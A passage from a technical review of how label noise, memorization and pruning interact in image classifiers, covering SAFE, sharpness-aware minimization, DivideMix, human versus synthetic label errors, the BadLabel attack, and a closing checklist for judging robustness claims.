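| 95% | 77.7% | 89.9% | 67.1% | 85.2% | 39.7% | 64.3% |

At 50 percent label noise, the accuracy of ordinary sparse training improves from 59.2 to 67.1 percent as sparsity rises, while SAFE's stays near 86. SAFE is a better pruning method in general, but that explains only part of its advantage. At 90 percent sparsity, its lead over ADMM is 1.5 points on clean labels (93.4 percent against 91.9) and almost 20 points at 50 percent noise.

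The results don't support the claim about sparsity in general, though, because the experiment doesn't test high enough sparsity. Lee and colleagues doubled the usual number of channels, so their ResNet-20 has roughly 1.1 million weights and still has about 54,000 at 95 percent sparsity. The best ResNet-18 that Quétu and Tartaglione found at 50 percent noise had only 13,000. ADMM's accuracy was still rising at 95 percent sparsity in both noisier settings, so it may peak at a higher sparsity. The table also has no results for a dense network, which would show how much sparsity had already helped.

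The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that sparsity of up to 95 percent was much less effective than SAFE against label noise. Even Quétu and Tartaglione's best pruned network, at 77.1 percent accuracy, was about 9 points behind SAFE at the same nominal noise rate. The architectures differ, but Quétu and Tartaglione's network was the larger one, which should hardly have put it at a disadvantage.

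Sparsity apparently contributes very little to SAFE's accuracy. At the two lower noise rates, accuracy barely changes between 70 and 90 percent sparsity, and at 75 percent noise it falls as sparsity rises. A dense network trained with the same uphill step might do just as well.

Lee and colleagues also interpret the ADMM results at 25 percent noise as sparse double descent, because accuracy drops until 80 percent sparsity and then recovers. The drop is 0.8 points, and the two accuracies being compared have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance. SAFE shows no such drop, but this is therefore weak evidence that flatness removes it.

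### Whether this contradicts the evidence against flatness

He and colleagues argued that flatness does not explain why heavy pruning improves accuracy. They asked whether ordinary pruning works by finding flat minima. With SAFE, Lee and colleagues changed the training to favour flat minima and measured what happened to accuracy. Their results seem to point the other way, but the two groups were answering different questions. Ordinary pruning could work by leaving too few weights to store the wrong labels, while SAFE works by making those labels harder to fit with the weights it has.

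Flatness may not be what makes SAFE work, either. Lee and colleagues measured $\lambda_{\max}$ in a small network on MNIST at 90 percent sparsity and found that SAFE reached a flatter minimum than ADMM, but they didn't measure it in the runs with noisy labels. The uphill step changes every update from the beginning of training, so it could slow the fitting of individual images however flat the final minimum is. Lee and colleagues also ran ADMM from its original code with default settings, so the two methods may differ in more than the uphill step.

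Other evidence does link pruning to flatness. Jin and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bartoldson and others found that pruning led to flatter minima and better final accuracy when it caused a larger immediate drop in accuracy. This work conflicts more directly with He and colleagues than SAFE does, because it proposes that flatness explains pruning's benefit.

Training dense and sparse networks on the same noisy labels, each with and without the uphill step, would help to settle the matter. The experimenter would record $\lambda_{\max}$ and the memorized fraction for each network. If flatness explains the benefit of pruning, sparse networks should be flatter than dense ones when both are trained without the uphill step, and networks of similar flatness should have similar accuracy at any sparsity. He and colleagues avoided comparing $\lambda_{\max}$ between networks with different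 numbers of weights because the comparison is awkward, but comparisons between networks of the same size would still be informative.

### Removing the dip and what it costs

Strong weight decay and distillation can both remove the dip in accuracy at moderate sparsity. Quétu and Milovanović (2023), in *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent*, worked out what each remedy costs. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at 10 percent noise, they compared three procedures:

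| Procedure | Test accuracy | Sparsity | Training cost, 10¹⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune to the end and pick the best network | 74.5% | 99.3% | 444 |
| Stop at the first drop | 68.1% | 95.6% | 289 |
| Strong weight decay, then stop at the first drop | 71.5% | 86.6% | 193 |

Removing the dip made the low-compute stopping rule safer, for less than half the compute of a full search. But the resulting network was 3 points less accurate than the best one and had far more weights. Anyone with enough compute to search the whole curve is better off leaving the dip in place.

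Distillation raises accuracy as well as removing the dip. The small network (the student) trains on a mixture of two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the cross-entropy with the given label, $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of a larger network, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose a training photograph of a cat has the label "truck". The first term pushes the student towards "truck". A pruned teacher that hasn't memorized the label will mostly predict "cat", so the second term pushes the student back towards "cat". A dense teacher that has memorized the label helps less, which fits the smaller gain that Quétu and Tartaglione found with a dense teacher at 20 percent noise.

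Most of the student's accuracy may come from the larger teacher, since the best pruned ResNet-18 reached 85.7 percent by itself at that noise rate, close to the student's 86.9. A control with a teacher of the student's own architecture would show how much the softer targets achieve alone. Quétu and Milovanović also report saving about a quarter of the training computation, but their figure is the same for the dense and the pruned teacher, so it can't include the many rounds of training needed to prune one.

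### Can pruning pick out the memorizing neurons?

Pruning would be ideal if some parts of a network stored the wrong labels and other parts learned the pattern that generalizes. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked for this division in two-layer networks trained on a much simpler task than image classification. The networks learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Liu and Lu trained them on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced up to 80 percent of the training answers with wrong ones.

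The advantage of this task is that researchers know what a correct solution looks like. When a network solves it, each neuron's weights form a wave as the input number runs from 0 to 112:

$$u_i = \lambda \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{113}\,\omega i + \varphi\right)$$

with a frequency $\omega$ and a shift $\varphi$ for each neuron. Liu and Lu kept the strongest frequency in each neuron and discarded everything else. Even after training with 80 percent wrong answers, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums, while the discarded part mainly reproduced the wrong answers. The network had learned addition, but its memorized answers covered this up. Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that inner layers can classify images better than the output is a milder case of the same thing.

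Liu and Lu then tried the equivalent of pruning. They ranked neurons by their largest possible effect on the output, or by how closely their weights resembled a wave, and kept however many top-ranked neurons gave the best accuracy on clean validation data. In wide enough networks, the neurons most useful for addition and those needed to reproduce the wrong answers formed separate groups. But keeping only the useful group improved accuracy much less than the frequency filter did, especially under heavy noise. Most neurons seem to carry part of the rule and part of the noise, so removing whole neurons can't separate the two cleanly.

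This limits what we can expect from pruning a trained network once and using it without retraining. We can conclude less from it about iterative pruning, in which retraining lets the remaining weights reorganize. There is also no equivalent of the frequency filter for natural images, such as photographs of cats.

Liu and Lu report another result that doesn't fit well with the usual account of training. At the very beginning, their networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones, and a three-layer network on MNIST did the same. In both cases they updated the weights using the whole training set at once instead of small batches, and they suggest that a mislabelled example then pushes the weights more. If the effect also occurs in ordinary training, rewinding to a very early epoch would not always remove all traces of the wrong labels.

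### Masking connections in the last layer

A more selective approach appears in *Label-Noise Resistant Learning via Optimal Brain Damage Masking* (2025). Optimal Brain Damage is a pruning rule from around 1990. Near a minimum, it estimates the rise in loss from removing a weight $w_i$ as

$$\Delta L_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The 2025 method draws on this theory to find connections in the final classifying layer that carry little activation, and masks them. The rest of the network keeps all its weights.

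The method also has a different aim from ordinary pruning. A wrong label produces an error at the output, and training passes that error back through the final layer to everything before it. Masking some of that layer's connections lets less of the error through, and the paper includes a proof that masking tightens an upper bound on the error that noise adds to the gradient. The method is meant to be added to existing noise-robust training, and the experiments combine the two. Its success would provide little evidence about whether a smaller network memorizes less, because the method hardly shrinks the network.

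### Pruning the data, and training methods built for noise

Jin and colleagues got their best results by removing images, which raises the question of whether to prune weights at all. People usually prune data to save computation. A common method, InfoBatch, skips many of the images with low loss in each epoch, on the assumption that the network has already learned them. When labels are noisy, this method tends to keep mislabelled images, because they have high loss.

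Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Loss Values*, replace the loss with a score based on its history. They correlate each image's loss over the last 25 epochs with the average loss on a small set of clean images:

$$s_i = \text{corr}\left(\left(\ell_i^{\,t-24}, \dots, \ell_i^{\,t}\right),\; \left(\bar{\ell}_{\text{clean}}^{\,t-24}, \dots, \bar{\ell}_{\text{clean}}^{\,t}\right)\right)$$

The loss on a correctly labelled image tends to fall along with the loss on the clean set. The loss on a mislabelled image moves erratically or even rises while the network learns the true classes. AlignPrune scores each image by how closely its loss follows the loss on the clean set, and discards images with low scores. The table shows final-epoch accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with symmetric label noise and about 30 percent of the data pruned.

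| Training data | CIFAR-10, 20% | 50% | 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 91.3% | 85.4% | 65.6% | 71.4% | 58.6% | 39.8% |
| Random subset, fixed before training | 89.0% | 81.2% | 57.6% | 67.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% |
| InfoBatch | 92.0% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% | 41.8% |
| InfoBatch with AlignPrune | 92.7% | 87.9% | 67.8% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 41.8% |

AlignPrune's gains over InfoBatch are mostly small. It adds 6.3 points on CIFAR-100 at 50 percent noise, but the gain falls to 1.5 points when AlignPrune prunes half the data. Ten clean images worked nearly as well as the full clean set in most conditions, and so did images that another method had picked out of the noisy data as probably clean.

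These accuracies are not comparable with those of the pruned networks above. Qin and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on all the images with 50 percent noise, still scored 85.4 percent at its final epoch, while the unprotected DivideMix baseline fell to 57.9 percent. Their training recipe must already prevent most of the memorization, which leaves little for data pruning to improve.

Training methods designed for noisy labels reach higher accuracy than any of these. Qin and colleagues name DivideMix, ELR+ and SOP+ as leading examples, and describe the general approach as correcting suspect labels with the network's own predictions. In 2020, DivideMix reached 93.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 80 percent noise. SAFE reached at most 67.0 percent at 75 percent noise, and AlignPrune 67.8 percent at 80 percent noise. The set-ups differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of 25 points.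 DivideMix needs more computation because it trains two networks together, but it can still learn what cats look like from a mislabelled photograph of one, which a pruned network can at best ignore.

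## Judging what the result says about robustness

Suppose a dense network loses 15 points of accuracy when a fifth of its training labels are random, and a pruned version loses only 5. The pruned network is then more robust to random wrong labels, at that rate and on that data set. Whether the result supports a broader conclusion, for example that the pruned network would also cope better with human labellers' mistakes, depends on how closely real errors resemble the artificial ones and on whether resisting wrong labels makes the network worse in other ways.

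### Small differences become large under noise

Adding wrong labels on purpose is a good test because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong and can raise the noise rate in steps to see whether an effect grows with it. The noise can also enlarge differences in overfitting that hardly show on clean data.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the training method behind SAFE's uphill step, is a good example. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent of the labels redrawn from the wrong classes. They used a version of SAM that computes the uphill step separately for each image. SAM's best accuracy was 17 points higher than SGD's, compared with 8 points higher on clean labels.

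To find out why, they split each image's gradient into two factors. One is the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The other is the Jacobian from the theory of early stopping, which describes how the outputs change as the weights change. They then applied the uphill step to one factor at a time.

| Training method | Best accuracy, 30% noise |
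|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM | 69.5% |
| SAM, uphill step in the prediction error only | 54.1% |
| SAM, uphill step in the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| SGD with a penalty that imitates the Jacobian part | 60.8% |

The prediction error had looked like the more promising explanation. In a linear model with two classes, the Jacobian doesn't depend on the weights, so SAM can act only through the error. It multiplies each image's pull on the weights by

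$$\frac{\sigma(-s+C)}{\sigma(-s)}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the given label and $C$ is the size of the uphill step times the length of the input. With $C = 1$, an image that the model already fits well ($s = 4$) pulls 2.6 times as hard as before, while one that it gets badly wrong ($s = -4$) pulls only 1 percent harder. Early in training, the well-fitted images are mostly the correctly labelled ones, so SAM keeps them in control of the weights for longer.

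The same reweighting occurs in the ResNet-18, but the table shows that it accounts for little of the gain there. Nearly all of it comes from the Jacobian. In a two-layer linear network, Baek and colleagues showed that this part of SAM works roughly like a penalty on the last layer's weights $v$ and on the values $h$ that feed into that layer. They added such a penalty to ordinary SGD:

$$L + \gamma_h \cdot \text{average}\,\lVert h \rVert + \gamma_v \lVert v \rVert^2$$

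The penalty improved accuracy by about 1 point on clean labels, a gain an experimenter could easily have dismissed, but by 8 points with 30 percent label noise.

SAM's advantage appeared when test accuracy peaked, long before the training loss had converged, so a flat final minimum can't have produced it. This adds to the doubt that flatness explains SAFE's success, although SAFE's scores come from the end of training.

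The 17-point gap would probably be a different size in other set-ups. Baek and colleagues used no augmentation and no learning-rate schedule, and their SGD network peaked at 52.5 percent, while the DivideMix baseline peaked at 79.4 percent under a nominal 50 percent noise. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, reports CIFAR-10 accuracy for the method ranging from 95.1 percent at the lowest of four noise rates to 77.9 percent at 80 percent noise. SAM also doesn't prevent memorization permanently. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) reports that at 60 percent noise SAM also began to fit the wrong labels later in training, so it still needed early stopping.

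Varying the noise rate can also test a proposed sign of memorization. Bathula and Joshi did this with the effective rank of the gradients, using a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and three seeds per rate:

| Noise rate | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak effective rank | 28.9 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 97.1 |

The peak rises with each increase in label noise, which is better evidence than a single comparison of clean and noisy labels. Half of the total rise comes between 0 and 20 percent noise, so the measure may be most sensitive at low rates, but 10 percent was not tested. More noise also leaves fewer correct labels, so the steady rise alone doesn't prove that memorization is the cause.

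### Human mistakes fall on particular images

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training set, with three workers per image, to compare artificial errors with real ones. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has five sets of labels for the same 50,000 images. One set uses the majority of the three answers, and three others use a single worker's answer per image. The "worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one.

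Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with cross-entropy on each set, and also on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. In the synthetic labels, for example, trucks were mislabeled as automobiles as often as in the human labels, but the mislabeled trucks were chosen at random. The last column below adds their reported gaps to the accuracies with human labels.

| Training labels | Labels that are wrong | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, synthetic errors |
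|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker (average of three sets) | 17.7% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three workers | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human errors did more damage than synthetic ones at every rate. With 9 percent of the labels wrong, human errors lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and synthetic errors by 0.8. Because the pattern of confusion between classes is the same in both columns, the difference must come from which images are mislabeled. People mislabel images that are easy to misread. If most trucks photographed from a certain angle are labeled "automobile", a network can learn that rule and apply it to new trucks, which it can't do when the wrong labels are scattered over random trucks.

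Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar appearance and found that the workers' labeling mistakes differed from group to group far more than chance would explain.

The gap between synthetic and human errors was small on CIFAR-100, where synthetic errors were only 1.2 points easier with 40.2 percent of the labels wrong. Some of the human labels counted as errors there were reasonable answers, such as "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish. The worst CIFAR-10N labels did not come from any single worker, so their 40.2 percent error rate is not a natural one.

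All the accuracies in the table are also far above what a network that had memorized every label would score (about 56 percent in the last row), so the comparison provides little evidence about networks trained to that point.

Methods built for noisy labels were much less sensitive than plain cross-entropy to whether the label errors were human or synthetic. DivideMix scored at most 0.4 points lower with human errors, and ELR scored slightly higher. Tests with synthetic noise therefore understated DivideMix's advantage over plain cross-entropy, which was 14.9 points on the worst human labels but only 6.2 on the matching synthetic labels.

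The effective rank can supply a short list of likely label errors, but it can't clean the data set. Bathula and Joshi tested it on the worst CIFAR-10N labels. Of the 100 images that raised it most, 94 percent were mislabelled, compared with 40 percent of all the images they examined. Over the whole set, however, it ranked a random mislabelled image above a random correct one only 61 percent of the time, where chance gives 50.

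### Labels chosen to do harm

Symmetric noise is mild partly because its wrong labels are chosen at random. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) asked how much damage the same number of wrong labels could do if chosen carefully. They trained a network on the correct labels for 120 epochs and used its outputs to keep a running score of how plausible each class was for each image. They then picked the images with the lowest score for any class and relabelled each with its lowest-scoring class. The resulting errors fall in clusters, often on the clearest examples of a class, instead of being spread thinly as they are with symmetric noise.

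The table compares an ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 and DivideMix on CIFAR-10. "Last" is the average over the final ten epochs.

| Noise rate | Ordinary, symmetric: best / last | Ordinary, BadLabel: best / last | DivideMix, symmetric: last | DivideMix, BadLabel: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 / 82.6% | 76.8 / 75.3% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| 40% | 79.9 / 64.8% | 58.8 / 55.7% | 94.7% | 57.7% |
| 60% | 69.8 / 41.4% | 39.6 / 35.7% | 94.6% | 16.2% |
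| 80% | 43.0 / 17.2% | 17.8 / 13.4% | 81.6% | 6.1% |

Early stopping hardly helps against BadLabel. At 40 percent symmetric noise, the ordinary network was 15 points better at its best epoch than at the end of training, but with BadLabel it was only 3 points better. The gap is smaller because the network fits BadLabel's wrong labels first, the reverse of the usual order.

This reversal also defeats DivideMix, which treats labels with a high loss as suspect. After a few epochs of training on BadLabel, the wrong labels have the lower loss, so the method tends to accept them and reject correct ones. At 60 percent noise, its accuracy was almost 20 points below the ordinary network's. Zhang, Song and colleagues tested ten other noise-robust methods, and BadLabel badly damaged all of them at the higher noise rates. Their own variant of DivideMix, designed with BadLabel in mind, reached 73.3 percent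 accuracy at 60 percent noise but only 25.2 percent at 80 percent noise.

BadLabel starts from the correct labels and searches for the most harmful changes. Accidental errors are very unlikely to produce such labels, so BadLabel is a poor guide to ordinary labelling mistakes. But it does refute the unqualified claim that a method tolerates 60 percent label noise, so such claims need to specify the kind of noise.

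### How many labels are wrong in real data sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and had five people check each flagged image. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that standard, 0.54 percent of labels are wrong in the CIFAR-10 test set, 5.85 percent in the CIFAR-100 test set and 5.83 percent in ImageNet's validation set. Errors that the algorithm missed would raise these figures. But many of the labels counted as wrong were unclear. Of the 54 in CIFAR-10, the checkers agreed on a different class for only 18.

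More thorough work has roughly doubled the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

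Even careful relabelling efforts can disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same images. The error rate was 11.1 percent by the new annotations and 15.7 percent by the earlier ones, and the two agreed on whether a label was right for only 86 percent of the images. For the CIFAR-10 test set, Guo counted a label as wrong if most people chose another class, which gave an error rate of 0.8 percent.

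Data sets collected cheaply from the web have noisier labels. Wei and colleagues list an estimate of 38 percent label noise for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures. A test noise level of 10 percent is close to the error rate of a well-known benchmark, and 20 percent is close to that of a single paid worker on CIFAR-10. Fifty percent is above all of these estimates.

Label errors in the test set matter too, because a network that repeats them is marked correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones, but did worse on the same images after people corrected the labels. On corrected ImageNet labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled images in the test set rose by 6 percent.

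When Benjelloun and colleagues trained on a simulated annotator's labels, their pruned networks repeated the annotator's mistakes more often than the dense ones did. Pruning therefore may not protect against systematic errors, even though comparing architectures of different sizes might suggest that it does. Pruning removes weights from one architecture, and its effect can differ from that of choosing a smaller architecture.

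### Rare images can look like mistakes

A photograph of a cat in a costume and a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" both look different from most images with that label. A network that learns only what those images share could fail to label either one "cat". Its accuracy under label noise would then improve, but its accuracy on unusual cats would fall.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much networks depend on such images. They scored each training image $i$ by

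$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i]$$

where "correct" means matching the given label, right or wrong. If 90 percent of networks match an image's label when they train on it and 20 percent match it otherwise, the score is 0.7. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the images. They could then compare the networks that had seen a given image with those that hadn't.

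About 32 percent of the ImageNet training images scored at least 0.3, and they were a mixture of unusual images and mislabelled ones. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but removing the mislabelled images should not have hurt accuracy, so the unusual ones probably contributed more to it than the difference suggests.

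Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 ImageNet test images on which accuracy depended strongly on one training image each. In the theory behind their work, a useful example of this kind can be statistically indistinguishable from a mistake, so a network has to fit some mistakes to do well on rare cases.

Difficulty alone is also a poor way to tell hard images from wrong labels. Guo looked at the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one comparison got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61 percent had a wrong label. Another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Removing every image that all the classifiers got wrong would eliminate many wrong labels but also many valid examples.

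The effective rank did better in a controlled test. At 50 percent symmetric noise, Bathula and Joshi compared the highest-loss correctly labelled images with the mislabelled images that the network had already fitted. Removing one of the mislabelled images lowered the rank by 0.075 on average, while removing one of the correctly labelled images raised it slightly. That is encouraging, but random wrong labels are cruder than human ones, and high loss is an imperfect sign that an image is rare, as they acknowledge.

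### What pruned networks lose

Pruning can do harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several sparsity levels on the original labels. They then counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
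|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The test used a 5 percent significance level for each class, so about 50 classes would appear affected by chance, and the result at 30 percent sparsity means little. The counts in the later rows are much too large to be explained by chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. On CIFAR-10 the effect was weaker, with two of the ten classes affected at 90 percent sparsity.

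Hooker and colleagues also identified images whose most common prediction differed between pruned and dense networks. People who reviewed a sample of these images from ImageNet judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of other images. They also judged that 44 percent required distinguishing very similar classes, compared with 9 percent of the others. So pruning changes predictions on both mislabelled and difficult images, and a lower score on these images is partly a failure to match bad labels.

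Jin and colleagues reply that the harm from pruning appears only at high sparsity. Their loss measurements on clean data support this, but their pruned networks did better because of extra training. Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks during a single training run, so those networks did not get the extra training.

The reply is less reassuring under label noise, because highly sparse networks do best there. The best ResNet-18 that Quétu and Tartaglione found at 20 percent noise had 99.8 percent of its weights pruned, while Hooker and colleagues pruned no more than 90 percent. A network pruned that heavily may well be the most accurate on average and still do badly on some classes. Reporting accuracy for each class would show whether it does.

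### Altered images

Robustness to wrong labels is different from adversarial robustness, which means resisting tiny image changes designed to cause an error. But memorization may connect the two, because an attacker could nudge an image into one of the small regions that a network forms around mislabelled training images. Arpit and colleagues saw more images near a class boundary as their networks fitted noise, which is consistent with this link.

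Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* that label noise is one cause of adversarial vulnerability, and support this with experiments and a proof for idealized conditions. Test accuracy needn't fall much, since ordinary images may rarely land in the small misclassified regions that an attacker would look for. They also found that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

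Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large, deep networks fitted every random label and stayed close to their best test accuracy, but the memorized labels may have done harm that accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure.

Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks were more sensitive than dense ones to blur, noise, fog and other corruptions of ImageNet images, and to a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. The sensitivity grew with sparsity. Pruning might still help when labels are noisy, since a heavily pruned network memorizes less. Those networks were trained without added label noise, and random corruptions are easier to withstand than deliberate attacks, so we can't tell from these results whether the reduced memorization would outweigh the added sensitivity. An experimenter could find out by training a dense and a pruned network on the same noisy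 labels and attacking both.

### A checklist for claims of robustness

- **How large is the advantage on clean labels?** SAM led SGD by 17 points at 30 percent noise, but 8 points of lead were there without any noise.
- **Is the baseline a good one?** The SGD network that SAM beat had a lower peak at 30 percent noise than the DivideMix baseline had at 50.
- **Does the score come from the best epoch or the last?** SAM also fits wrong labels if training goes on long enough, and a best-epoch score conceals this.
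- **Has anyone tried human errors?** Nine percent of wrong labels cost an ordinary network 0.8 points when the errors were synthetic and 5.2 when people had made them.
- **Does the claim name the kind of noise?** At a rate of 60 percent, DivideMix scored 94.6 percent with symmetric noise and 16.2 percent with BadLabel.
- **How reliable are the test labels?** About 12 percent are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, and a network can gain points by repeating such errors.
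- **What happened to individual classes and unusual images?** At 50 percent sparsity, overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than a point while 170 classes departed significantly from the average.
- **Does "robust" also refer to altered images?** If so, the claim needs a separate test, because pruned networks coped worse with blur and fog than dense ones.
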